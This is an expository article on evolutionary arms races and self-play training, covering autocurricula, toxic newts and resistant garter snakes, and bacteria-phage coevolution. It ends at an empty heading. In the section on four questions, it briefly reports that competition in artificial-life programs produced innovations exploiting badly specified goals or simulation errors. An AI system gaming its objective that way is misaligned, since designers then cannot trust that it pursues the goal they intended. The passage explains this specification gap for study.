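# Arms races as drivers of open-ended capability in evolution and multi-agent training

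## Arms races, self-play and the idea of an autocurriculum

An evolutionary arms race is a process of reciprocal adaptation in which each side's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. Cheetahs catch the slowest gazelles, so gazelles evolve to run faster, which in turn favours faster cheetahs. Biologists have used the idea to explain speed, armour, poison and camouflage, and some have extended it to the growth of the human brain. Computer scientists borrowed it because a program that learns by practice needs challenges, and an opponent that is also learning keeps supplying new ones that nobody had to write. Programs trained this way have surpassed human experts at Go and chess, and simulated agents playing hide-and-seek have learned to use objects as tools. Researchers are interested in arms races as a possible source of open-endedness, the continued production of new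 and meaningful forms or skills with no end point in sight (formal definitions differ). Whether arms races can produce it is an open question in both fields.

### Arms races in biology

The phrase dates from 1940, when the British biologist Hugh Cott wrote of an "armament race" between hunters and hunted, in a passage that Richard Dawkins quotes in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009). Cott argued that nobody can call an insect's camouflage excessive without knowing how well its enemies see, just as nobody can call a battle-cruiser's armour too heavy without knowing how powerful the enemy's guns are.

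Dawkins and John Krebs set out the general theory in 1979 in *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which then evolves in response. If this happens in both directions, a runaway escalation may follow. The race takes place between lineages over generations, and a single chase between a cheetah and a gazelle is only one of the many trials that decide which genes spread.

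Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether the sides belong to the same species, and by whether they compete for the same thing (a symmetric race) or play opposed roles (an asymmetric one). Cuckoos and the birds that raise cuckoo chicks are in an asymmetric race between species. Queen and worker ants, whose interests differ over how the colony invests in offspring, are in an asymmetric race within a species. Males that fight other males of their species are in a symmetric race, which Dawkins and Krebs thought might help explain why many lineages evolve larger bodies over time. They doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge into different ways of life, though Dawkins's later book gives the example of forest trees of different species competing for light.

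They also asked which side should be ahead, and their best-known answer is the life-dinner principle, named after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for a meal. According to the passage in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, a fox with a mutation that makes it lose races misses some dinners but may still breed, whereas a similar mutation in a rabbit will usually disappear when the rabbit is eaten. Selection for speed should therefore be stronger in rabbits.

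Dawkins himself supplied the counterweight in 1982, with the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits seldom meet one, and a slow rabbit has a good chance of breeding anyway, while every fox has to catch rabbits to live. The two principles pull in opposite directions, and for four decades they remained verbal arguments. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put them into one model. Let there be $N_x$ prey and $N_y$ predators. Each predator makes $a$ attacks per unit of time, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$. An individual prey animal then dies at the rate $\mu_x + apN_y/N_x$, where $\mu_x$ stands for all other causes of death. A predator dies at the rate $\mu_y + b/(ap)$, where $b$ measures how badly it takes going hungry. Fitness is expected lifespan, the reciprocal of the death rate. Comparing the proportional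 gain in lifespan that each side gets from a small shift of $p$ in its favour, McLean and colleagues found that selection is stronger on the prey only if

$$b < (ap)^2 \, \frac{N_y}{N_x} \, \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}.$$

Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half the attacks succeed, and other causes of death are equally common for predators and prey. With equal numbers of predators and prey, the life-dinner principle holds for any $b$ below 0.25. With ten prey to each predator, the threshold drops to 0.025. Since prey normally outnumber their predators, often greatly, the rare-enemy effect can easily outweigh the life-dinner principle. McLean and colleagues keep the principle as an "all else being equal" effect, and cite research on food webs in which traits for catching prey typically evolve faster than traits for escaping.

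Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle into a state that neither can improve by small steps, as flowers and bees may have done, or the two may cycle endlessly. Escalation often stops because of the resources it consumes, as Dawkins illustrates with a forest. If every tree stopped at ten feet, the forest would catch about as much sunlight as it does now and use less wood. But a single eleven-foot mutant would overshadow its neighbours and spread, until all the trees stood at eleven feet, growing the extra trunk but getting no extra light. A twelve-foot mutant would then have the same advantage. Growth stops at the height where the resources a tree needs to grow another foot outweigh the benefit of the added light.

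### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a number as its reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards normally counting for somewhat less than early ones. The agent learns by trial and error how to earn the rewards that a human designer has defined.

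In self-play, the agent's opponent is another learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself, and a broader usage also includes other agents that train alongside. The practical advantage is that the opponent matches the agent's skill. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a beginner who trains directly against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive any reward to learn from. Against a copy of itself, the beginner wins about half the time from the start, and the copy improves along with it.

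This has a price, which a little notation makes plain. Write $u(\pi, \rho)$ for the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns against opponents who use the policies $\rho$. In a one-player task there is no $\rho$, and a given policy is worth the same on Monday as on Friday. In self-play, training at step $t$ pushes the agent towards whatever raises $u(\pi, \rho_t)$, and by step $t+1$ the opponents have learned too, so the quantity to raise is now $u(\pi, \rho_{t+1})$. The change in the agent's score from one step to the next has two parts:

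$$u(\pi_{t+1},\rho_{t+1}) - u(\pi_t,\rho_t) = \big[u(\pi_{t+1},\rho_{t+1}) - u(\pi_t,\rho_{t+1})\big] + \big[u(\pi_t,\rho_{t+1}) - u(\pi_t,\rho_t)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much the agent's own learning changes its score against today's opponents. The second measures how much the opponents' learning changes the score of an agent whose policy stays fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows paper wins every round against opponents who always show rock. If they switch to scissors, it loses every round, although its policy has not changed. An objective is nonstationary when what it rewards shifts during learning, as happens here because the score depends on others who also learn. Engineers usually treat this as a nuisance, since it can keep training from converging.

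### The autocurriculum

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto written at the AI company DeepMind, treats the difficulty that other players create as a source of learning. It opens with a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones in between turns this trivial puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

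They argued that most AI research was limited to single agents. An agent could become only as clever as its training environment required, so progress depended on people building more and more environments by hand, much as studios build video games. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem". They proposed that living things had got around it because each species is part of the environment of others, so any innovation in one creates a new problem for the rest.

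In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a teacher arranges to help a learner along. Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for a sequence that arises because learners keep changing one another's problems. They define a challenge as a change in the adaptive landscape that a learner faces, meaning a change in how well its possible behaviours work. For example, when one player changes strategy, the other's best reply becomes one it has not yet learned. Once it learns that reply, that changes how well the first player's strategies work, and so on. Leibo and colleagues apply this definition of a challenge to evolving species, learning agents and whole societies, and they say autocurricula can come from the strains of cooperation as well as from rivalry.

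An old difficulty in reinforcement learning is that agents tend to get stuck if they always do what has worked best so far, but waste most of their time if they try things at random. Under an autocurriculum, an agent that only pursues its best current option still ends up trying new ones, because its rivals keep making that option less effective. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

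They wrote that it would "perhaps not" produce enough different problems to replace the human designers. A game with the structure of rock-paper-scissors can repeat the same few challenges for ever, with no innovations accumulating. If an agent forgets how to beat its old opponents, their strategies can succeed again, which is why successful self-play systems usually keep a large and varied stock of past policies to train against. They also noted that if competition were enough, other animals should have accumulated innovations as humans have. They suggested that long cultural memory lets human groups avoid repeating the same cycles.

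Five years later Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, Leibo among them, were more definite about the limits. They wrote that in two-player zero-sum games, as skill rises, the policies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, so the agents stop meeting anything new. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) nonetheless states that an autocurriculum could in theory sustain unbounded innovation, limited only by the strategies that the environment allows and by the agents' capacity to learn. Those limits are a substantial qualification, because Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect worthwhile strategies to run out.

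The meaning of "autocurriculum" has also shifted. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model that handles both images and text assesses what the agents can currently do and recommends an interesting next task. The model's role is closer to a teacher's than a rival's, so the argument from competition does not automatically apply.

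### When a level score hides the answer

Suppose two runners race each other over a mile every Saturday for a year, and each wins half the races. Both may have cut their time from seven minutes to six, stayed at seven, or slowed to eight. The list of winners would look the same in all three cases. In the notation above, the two brackets may be large and cancel, or they may both be zero.

A stopwatch can show whether runners have improved, but there is no equivalent measure for a fox's hunting, because its success depends on the rabbits. McLean and colleagues built a second model, of running speed, in which the average success of attacks depends only on the gap between the two species' mean speeds. If both species gain two units of speed, predators that used to catch half of the prey they attacked still catch half. If the new predators attacked the old prey, however, the model's formula gives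 a success rate of about 92 per cent. Biologists call this running to stay in place the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass*. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the hypothesis that species have to keep evolving to survive their enemies, while their fitness on average does not change. The paper distinguishes three modes of Red Queen dynamics, one of which is escalation.

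Experimenters who evolve robots or programs can keep old competitors for a rematch. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) uses such rematches to separate local progress (improvement against current opponents) from historical progress (against earlier opponents) and global progress (against opponents the competitor has never met). It also shows how steady local progress can bring both populations back to where they started. Suppose one population plays A, which beats the other population's B. The second population finds C, which beats A, and the first replies with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second population goes back to B, and the first goes back to A. Every move was an improvement when the population made it. This is fluctuating selection, which favours whatever beats the currently common opponent. Escalation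 is a sustained rise in one direction, so that later forms beat earlier opponents as well.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon define an arms race as a sequence in which newcomers consistently outperform their ancestors. They warn that such a lineage may still be poor by wider standards. Winning every rematch against its ancestors shows only that it can beat opponents from its own history.

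### Three claims and four questions

Three claims about arms races can each be true without the others, though discussions often combine them: that the race continues, that the competitors become more complex, and that they become better at other things. Populations stuck in a cycle can race forever without improving. In Simione and Nolfi's experiments with simulated predator and prey robots, performance sometimes improved without behaviour becoming more complex. Conversely, in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), simulated prey evolved increasingly intelligent behaviour while predators and prey kept changing strategies in response to each other, without escalating. An arms race can also reduce other abilities. Dawkins notes that the resources a gazelle's body uses for long legs and muscle are unavailable for other things, such as raising young,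 and that long thin legs break more easily.

Four questions apply to any arms race, in nature or in a computer. The first is whether ability rose or only changed. Rematches against old opponents help to answer this, and a measure independent of the contest is better. The second is whether the race stopped or slowed because of the burden of further improvement, extinction, a cycle, or the end of the experiment. The third is whether the ability transferred, meaning that the competitors did better in some setting other than the one that trained them. The fourth is whether an observer could have predicted what the competitors would learn. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that competition in artificial-life programs has surprised the programs' makers by producing innovations that exploited badly specified goals or errors in the simulation. Such cases are examples of a specification gap, the difference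 between the goal designers wrote down and what the system learns in pursuing it.

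## Toxic newts and resistant garter snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live along the west coast of North America, carry a nerve poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) reports that some hold up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill ten to twenty people. The common garter snake, *Thamnophis sirtalis*, can still eat these newts. This is one of the few natural arms races in which researchers can measure predator and prey on the same scale, by comparing the milligrams of toxin a newt contains with the milligrams a snake can tolerate.

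### How the poison works and how snakes resist it

Nerves and muscles depend on proteins called sodium channels to carry electrical signals. Each channel forms a pore in the cell's membrane that opens when the voltage across the membrane changes, letting in positively charged sodium ions. These ions change the voltage a little further along, which opens the next channels and spreads the signal. A molecule of tetrodotoxin plugs the outer mouth of the pore. *Sodium Channel β Subunits* (2024) explains that the muscles, including the diaphragm, then stop responding. Severe poisoning kills by stopping breathing.

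Resistant snakes have a few altered amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) around the pore, which change its shape so that the toxin binds poorly. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability*, made frog egg cells produce different versions of the snakes' muscle channel and measured the toxin concentration that blocked half the channels. It was 50 nanomolar for the ancestral version and only 65 for a version with one substitution. For a Californian version with four substitutions, in a protein of 1,875 amino acids, it was 13,000, or 260 times the ancestral figure. Snakes in California and in the Pacific Northwest evolved resistance separately, though both lineages started with the same substitution.

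### Measuring both sides in milligrams

To measure resistance, researchers time a snake along a four-metre track, inject it with toxin and time it again. The dose that cuts its speed by half is the measure. They scale the dose to the snake's weight, using a unit of 0.01429 micrograms of toxin per gram of snake, and multiply by 40, because it takes 40 times as much toxin to have the same effect by mouth as by injection. Take a snake of 53 grams that slows to half speed at an injected dose of 100 units. The equivalent meal is

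$$100 \times 0.00001429 \times 53 \times 40 \approx 3.0 \text{ milligrams},$$

so a newt with 3 milligrams of toxin in its skin would be an exact match for it.

Hanifin and colleagues made this comparison at 28 localities across 2,000 kilometres, from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used existing data on 2,449 snakes. Average toxicity ranged from undetectable to 4.69 milligrams per newt, and the more toxic newts tended to live alongside the more resistant snakes. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that ranking the localities by newt toxicity and by snake resistance gives the same order.

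A correlation like this doesn't show that the two sides are keeping pace, because it would be just as high if the snakes were ten times ahead everywhere. Hanifin and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if the local snakes ate the local newts. A snake that drops below 15 per cent of its normal speed is paralysed or dead, and the newt gets away. A snake that keeps more than 85 per cent is effectively unharmed, and the newt dies. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the individual newt and snake. They called a locality mismatched if its whole range of newts fell outside the limits.

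Ten of the 28 localities were mismatched, and in every one the snakes' resistance outmatched the newts' toxin. At six of them, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes had about as little resistance as garter snakes that have never met toxic newts. The arms race had probably never begun there, although Hanifin and colleagues could not rule out that it had begun and then lapsed. The other four localities are in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada. The newts there were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes were the most resistant known and could eat them without ill effect. Hanifin and colleagues inferred that these populations had been through an arms race and that the snakes had escaped it, probably on one or two occasions.

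The snakes' ability to resist the toxin did rise. Some western populations tolerate 10 to 1,000 times as much toxin as other garter snakes, and this measure doesn't depend on how toxic the local newts are. The order of events is an inference, however, because today's snakes can't be tested against their ancestors. Hanifin and colleagues instead treat localities with different levels of toxicity as stages of a single process.

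### Why a complete mismatch suspends the race

Suppose the newts in a pond carry between 1 and 3 milligrams of toxin, and the local snakes feel no effect below 10. A mutant newt with 4 milligrams still gets eaten, and a mutant snake that can tolerate 20 eats no better than its neighbours. The snakes go on eating newts, but selection no longer favours small increases in toxicity or resistance. The same would hold if the newts were far too toxic for the snakes, since a slightly more resistant snake would still die.

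Plotted against dose, a snake's speed follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Hanifin and colleagues estimated the slope over the range of newts that each snake population actually meets, and at the mismatched localities it was close to zero. They also measured how far each locality lay from a perfect match. If $x$ is the base-ten logarithm of the dose that halves a snake's speed, and $y$ is the logarithm of the toxin in an average newt, the distance is

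$$d = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Mismatched localities had values of $d$ above 0.6, meaning that the snakes' half-speed dose was more than about seven times the amount of toxin in the average newt. A newt population that far behind cannot catch up through small increases in toxicity, because no small increase helps. The race can resume only if mutation or newts arriving from elsewhere introduce much higher toxicity.

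It is easier to explain how snakes could take such a lead than how newts could. Resistance depends heavily on a few positions in one protein, so it can rise in large jumps. Hanifin and colleagues attributed the extreme resistance of one escaped population to a single amino acid. The work on frog egg cells suggests a longer path, in which the Californian channel gained its four substitutions in steps. The first step took the channel only from 50 to 65 nanomolar, so nearly all of the 260-fold gain must have come later. Newts at Benton in Oregon are far more toxic than those at the escaped localities, so a limit on newt toxicity does not seem to explain the snakes' lead.

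### What resistance costs the snake

The part of the sodium channel that binds the toxin also lets sodium through. It hardly varies among vertebrates, and changing it impairs the channel. In *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023) put the resistance mutations of two garter snake species into a rat muscle sodium channel. The total current fell by 30 per cent with the mutations of *Thamnophis atratus* and by 50 per cent with those of *Thamnophis sirtalis*. The number of channels and their likelihood of opening did not change, but each channel passed less sodium. The loss was larger in muscles from the snakes themselves, where a single twitch of a resistant muscle produced about a third of the normal force in *atratus* and about a fifth in *sirtalis*.

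The effect on whole animals is smaller and less consistent. In the 2018 study, Hague and colleagues compared the crawling speeds of 172 newborn snakes. In California, snakes with the four-substitution channel were slower than those with the ancestral one. In the Pacific Northwest, where resistance is less extreme, the channel made no detectable difference, so the slowing may appear only late in an arms race. The two teams also disagree about the mechanism. Hague and colleagues found that the Californian channel needs a stronger electrical stimulus to open, while del Carlo and colleagues found no such change. They may have got different results because one team worked with a snake's channel and the other with a rat's. The defect that either team reported would weaken a muscle.

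Slow snakes are easier prey for birds and mammals, and del Carlo and colleagues suggest that this disadvantage limits resistance and helps explain why the resistant channels occur only in certain areas. The suggestion is reasonable, but neither team measured how many resistant snakes survive or breed in the wild, so the size of the effect is unknown. The disadvantage should also matter after snakes have escaped the arms race, because those with far more resistance than they need would be expected to lose the excess gradually. If that were happening, some mismatched localities should have intermediate levels of toxin and resistance, but Hanifin and colleagues found none.

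### Whether the newts are racing too

An arms race requires both sides to respond, and the evidence for the newts' response is much weaker. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine sites along 611 kilometres of Washington and Oregon. At every site the two species were closely enough matched for selection to act on both. The team measured toxin and resistance, and also compared the animals' DNA at more than a thousand places where selection appears to have had no effect. Differences at such places build up by chance, and show which populations share recent ancestors or still interbreed. If newts have adapted to their local snakes, their toxicity should depart from the pattern of these chance differences.

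Snake resistance rises from north to south, but it does not closely follow the snakes' background ancestry. The midpoint of the rise was 310 kilometres from the midpoint of the background genetic change. In the newts, the midpoints for toxicity and background genetic change were only 19 kilometres apart. The newts' background ancestry accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation in their toxicity between sites, and the resistance of local snakes explained none of the rest. Newt toxicity explained about half of the variation in snake resistance, and the snakes' own ancestry added nothing significant.

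This undercuts the usual interpretation of the correlation. Newts might differ in toxicity because of history or climate, with snakes simply adapting to the newts they find. Toxin and resistance would then vary together from place to place, but this would not be an arms race, because only the snakes would have responded to their opponents. Hague and colleagues still think that reciprocal selection probably produced the extreme toxicity of central Oregon, and that interbreeding between neighbouring populations then smoothed it into a gradient that resembles the newts' ancestry. The causes are also hard to separate using nine sites along a coast, because ancestry, climate and distance all change together from north to south.

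Alaska allows a cleaner comparison because it has newts but, as far as anyone has documented, no resistant garter snakes. In *Toxicity and population structure of the Rough‐Skinned Newt (Taricha granulosa)*, Hague, Avila and colleagues (2016) expected toxicity there to be uniformly low. The average was low, as it should be if snakes drive toxicity up elsewhere, but populations differed. At one site 95 per cent of the newts had detectable toxin, while 15 kilometres away on the same island none did, although the two populations were genetically almost indistinguishable. One Alaskan newt carried 2.6 milligrams, comparable to the average in toxic populations that live with resistant snakes, so something other than these snakes can evidently make a newt very toxic.

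The toxin is also older than the arms race. *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts* (Gendreau, Hornsby and colleagues, 2021) puts the toxin's origin at about 30 million years ago, in the ancestors of a wider group of newts, and treats the race with garter snakes as having increased a toxicity that already existed. Toxin-producing bacteria have since been found on the newts' skin, but *Normal table of post-embryonic larval development for the California newt, Taricha torosa* (2026) notes that how the newts acquire and keep their poison is still an open question. According to *Lack of tetrodotoxin analogues and individual metabolomic profiling* (2026), biologists still do not know which organisms can make tetrodotoxin, or how. If a newt's toxicity depends partly on its bacteria or its food, its offspring may not inherit it, and snakes could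 kill the less toxic newts for generations without making the population much more toxic. Popular Science's *Female Taricha newts are more poisonous than males* reports that the poison may also have a role in mating, since the difference in toxicity between the sexes may help newts choose mates.

It is therefore well established that garter snakes evolved resistance in response to the newts' toxin. The newts may also have evolved greater toxicity in response to the snakes, which is plausible in places like central Oregon but uncertain across most of the range.

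### A narrow trait, partly predictable

Resistance to tetrodotoxin lets a snake eat animals that contain it. Nothing in these studies suggests that resistance helps with catching fish or frogs, and weaker muscles could make a snake worse at both. Williams, Brodie and Brodie, in *A Resistant Predator and its Toxic Prey* (2004), found that a snake retains toxin in its liver for a month or more after eating a single newt. For several weeks, the liver holds enough to disable or kill birds and mammals, according to Scientific American's *Poisonous Snakes Can't Resist Toxic Toad Tucker...or Can They?*, so eating a newt may give the snake some protection against its own predators. But this protection depends on the newt's toxin, and the race has given the snake no general ability that it could apply to new problems. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* (2026) notes that the race involves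 a single toxin and a few ion channels, whereas most traits through which species affect one another depend on many genes. This simplicity makes the race easy to measure, but it also makes the race a doubtful guide to how something like a brain evolves.

A biologist who knew how the toxin binds could have predicted much of what the snakes evolved. *Thamnophis atratus* and *Thamnophis sirtalis* are only distantly related within their genus, yet they independently made the same substitution at the same position in the muscle channel. Resistance also evolves in a fairly regular order. Gendreau and colleagues describe a sequence in which the channels of the heart and the peripheral nerves become resistant first, and the muscle channel follows only in snakes that face highly toxic prey. It would have been harder to predict which species would lead the arms race. The life-dinner principle favours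 the prey, but Hanifin and colleagues found the predator ahead at every mismatched locality, perhaps because a snake that attacks too toxic a newt can die.

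## Bacteria and viruses evolved together in the laboratory

Biologists can freeze part of a bacterial population, let the rest go on evolving, and thaw the sample later to test it against phages (viruses that infect bacteria) from a different time. Nobody can test today's garter snakes against the newts of a thousand years ago this way. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) describes how a lytic phage can reproduce only by killing its host. It attaches to a molecule on the cell's surface (its receptor), multiplies inside the cell and bursts it open. Bacteria can become resistant by altering or losing the receptor, and phages can respond by altering the tail fibres they attach with or by switching to another receptor.

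### Opponents from the past, present and future

In a time-shift test, researchers expose bacteria from one point in an experiment to phages from earlier, from the same time and from later, and count how many bacteria the phages can infect. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, worked out what to expect. If both sides are escalating, phages from further in the future have accumulated more improvements and should infect more of the bacteria. Under fluctuating selection, infection should rise and fall as the time gap grows. These made-up figures give the percentage of bacteria infected:

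| Phages come from | 6 weeks earlier | 2 weeks earlier | Same time | 2 weeks later | 6 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 10 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 90 |
| Fluctuating selection | 66 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 34 |

The second row follows from a simple model that Gandon and colleagues used. There are two types of bacteria and two types of phage, and each phage type infects one type of bacterium. The frequencies of the types swing around one half, by an amount $A$ in the bacteria and $A'$ in the phages. One full swing takes a time $T$, and the phages follow the bacteria with a lag $L$. If the phages come from a time $D$ after the bacteria, the average proportion infected is

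$$W(D) = \frac{1}{2} + AA'\cos\frac{2\pi(D-L)}{T}.$$

The table uses $A = A' = 0.4$, an eight-week period and a two-week lag. The rows are identical for gaps of up to two weeks, so an experimenter who tests only recent opponents can mistake a cycle for an arms race.

Decaestecker and colleagues found a natural example of the second pattern in a pond. They revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of mud deposited over about 30 years. The parasites infected water fleas of their own time better than earlier or later ones. Gandon and colleagues point out that steady escalation cannot produce this result.

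### Races that ended after one round

Early laboratory experiments mostly used a strain of *Escherichia coli* called B, and the arms races were short. Koskella and Brockhurst define a cycle as the evolution of resistance followed by the evolution of phages that overcome it, and report that these arms races lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. In the shortest, the phages never overcame the bacteria's first resistance, and in the longest they overcame the first but not the second.

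Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this in 1985 by arguing that many mutations can damage or remove a bacterium's receptor, but few let a phage attach to an altered or new one. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, cites their estimate that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre.

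Phages often persisted in such cultures anyway, but this doesn't show that they were still evolving in response to the bacteria. Dennehy thinks it more likely that some susceptible bacteria survived in films on the vessel walls and kept a small phage population going. When Schrag and Mittler prevented these films by repeatedly moving the culture to fresh vessels, the phages died out.

The choice of organisms may also have shortened the arms races. *E. coli* B had long been grown in laboratories and has defects in the surface molecules to which many phages attach. The phages had spent many generations specialising on this one strain.

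### Two hundred generations of escalation

Researchers began to see longer races when they used bacteria more recently taken from nature. The best-studied pair is *Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25, which came from a sugar beet leaf, and the phage Φ2 (phi-2). Researchers typically grow both in a small tube of broth and move a hundredth of the contents to fresh broth every two days, which gives the bacteria about seven generations between transfers. In 2002 Buckling and Rainey reported that phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more. They also tested much longer gaps, and Gandon and colleagues judged the results as a whole consistent with escalation.

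According to Koskella and Brockhurst, escalation lasts for roughly the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations. One resistance mutation after another spreads through the bacteria, and each time a phage mutation restores infection. The bacteria come to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages come to infect a wider range of bacteria.

Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that this escalation slows down. They tested infectivity and sequenced the phage's tail-fibre gene. Fluctuating selection on individual types was present throughout, and it became more important as gains in resistance and infectivity slowed. In experiments of about 450 generations, the ranges of resistance and infectivity eventually level off, while the types within them continue to rise and fall. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off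 between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* reports a similar pattern in another bacterium, whose resistance rose until about the tenth transfer and then stayed level until the thirtieth.

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being able to resist or infect many types. Dennehy notes that some of Hall's populations did produce bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium, so a shortage of mutations does not explain why the average levelled off. There is also some direct evidence of the disadvantages. Resistance mutations in *Pseudomonas* alter surface molecules that the cell needs for other purposes, and in other bacteria resistance can impair the use of carbon or increase susceptibility to different phages. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving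 Antagonistic Interactions*, measured a disadvantage of broad infectivity in individual Φ2 phages. Its cause is less clear, though generalist phages seem to grow more slowly.

### How costs turn a race into a cycle

Biologists use two standard genetic models of infection. The gene-for-gene model comes from research on flax and a fungus that attacks it. Ashby, Gupta and Buckling (2014), in *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution*, write each bacterium and phage as a string of 0s and 1s. A 1 in the bacterium's string is a resistance gene, and a 1 at the same position in the phage's string cancels it. If $h_k$ and $p_k$ are the digits at position $k$, the number of resistance genes that still work is

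$$d = \sum_k h_k(1-p_k),$$

and the phage's infectivity is $\sigma^d$, where $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a phage 100 is a tenth as infective on a bacterium 110 as on an unprotected one. A phage 111 infects every bacterium at full strength. Each resistance gene also has a cost, which multiplies the bacterium's chance of reproducing by $e^{-\eta}$.

Suppose $\eta = 0.2$, and both sides start at 000. The first bacterium to acquire a resistance gene reproduces 18 per cent less readily but is only a tenth as easy to infect, so its type spreads. Phages of type 100 then spread too, and the gene no longer protects the bacteria but still slows their reproduction. After three such rounds, both sides are 111. The bacteria are as easy to infect as they were at the start, but reproduce at 55 per cent of their original rate. A bacterium of type 000 would now be no easier to infect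 than its neighbours and would reproduce much faster, so susceptible bacteria return. Phages then no longer need their infectivity genes, which also carry a penalty, so phages with fewer of them regain the advantage and the cycle can begin again. If the genes carry no penalty, both sides accumulate 1s until every position is 1.

The matching-allele model has no generalists. A phage must match a bacterium exactly to infect it, so a 111 phage can infect a 111 bacterium but not a 110 bacterium. Phages that infect the most common type of bacterium do best, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common. This model usually produces fluctuating selection, whereas the gene-for-gene model tends to produce an arms race if greater resistance and a wider host range have only small drawbacks.

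Most phage experiments fit the gene-for-gene model better. Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 studies in which the bacteria a specialist phage could infect tended to be a subset of those a generalist could infect. But the model fits the later Φ2 results imperfectly. Ashby and colleagues note that the model with fitness costs predicts alternation between broad and narrow ranges, while Hall and colleagues found types with similar ranges replacing one another.

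The genetics also matter less than the two models suggest. In *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017) modelled parasites that differ only in how infective they are to all hosts. If resistance and infectivity involved trade-offs, changes in the amount of disease were still enough to drive cycles. They argue that trade-offs or physical limits eventually stop an arms race, so fluctuating selection is the only kind of change that can continue indefinitely in a constant environment.

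### More food, longer escalation

If fitness costs end the escalation, reducing them should prolong it. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) grew *Pseudomonas* with the phage Φ2 in rich broth and in broth with a tenth of the nutrients, with six populations in each. At six points over 12 transfers, they isolated 20 bacteria and 20 phages from every population. They then tested every bacterium against every phage from the same population, which made 14,400 pairings per population.

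Five of the six populations in rich broth showed an arms race, compared with two of the six in poor broth. In three of the poor-broth populations, resistance and infectivity changed significantly but in no consistent direction. Generalists evolved readily there too, but types with narrower ranges often replaced them. The twelve transfers covered only about 80 bacterial generations, well within the period when this pair's arms race normally escalates, so poor food did more than slightly hasten the usual slowdown.

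This supports the explanation that resistance reduces fitness less in well-fed bacteria, but does not isolate that effect. Well-fed bacteria are also more numerous and meet phages more often, which makes resistance more valuable. In the team's mathematical model, either effect alone could turn cycles into escalation, and both probably occurred in the tubes. Steady conditions also seem to matter. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports that *Pseudomonas* and Φ2 escalate less when nutrient levels change quickly, because new mutations then spread less easily through the population.

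Coevolution in nature may often resemble that in the nutrient-poor broth. In soil, where resistance reduces the fitness of *Pseudomonas* much more than in rich broth, Gómez and Buckling found fluctuating selection from the start. On horse chestnut leaves, phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*.

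### A new way into the cell

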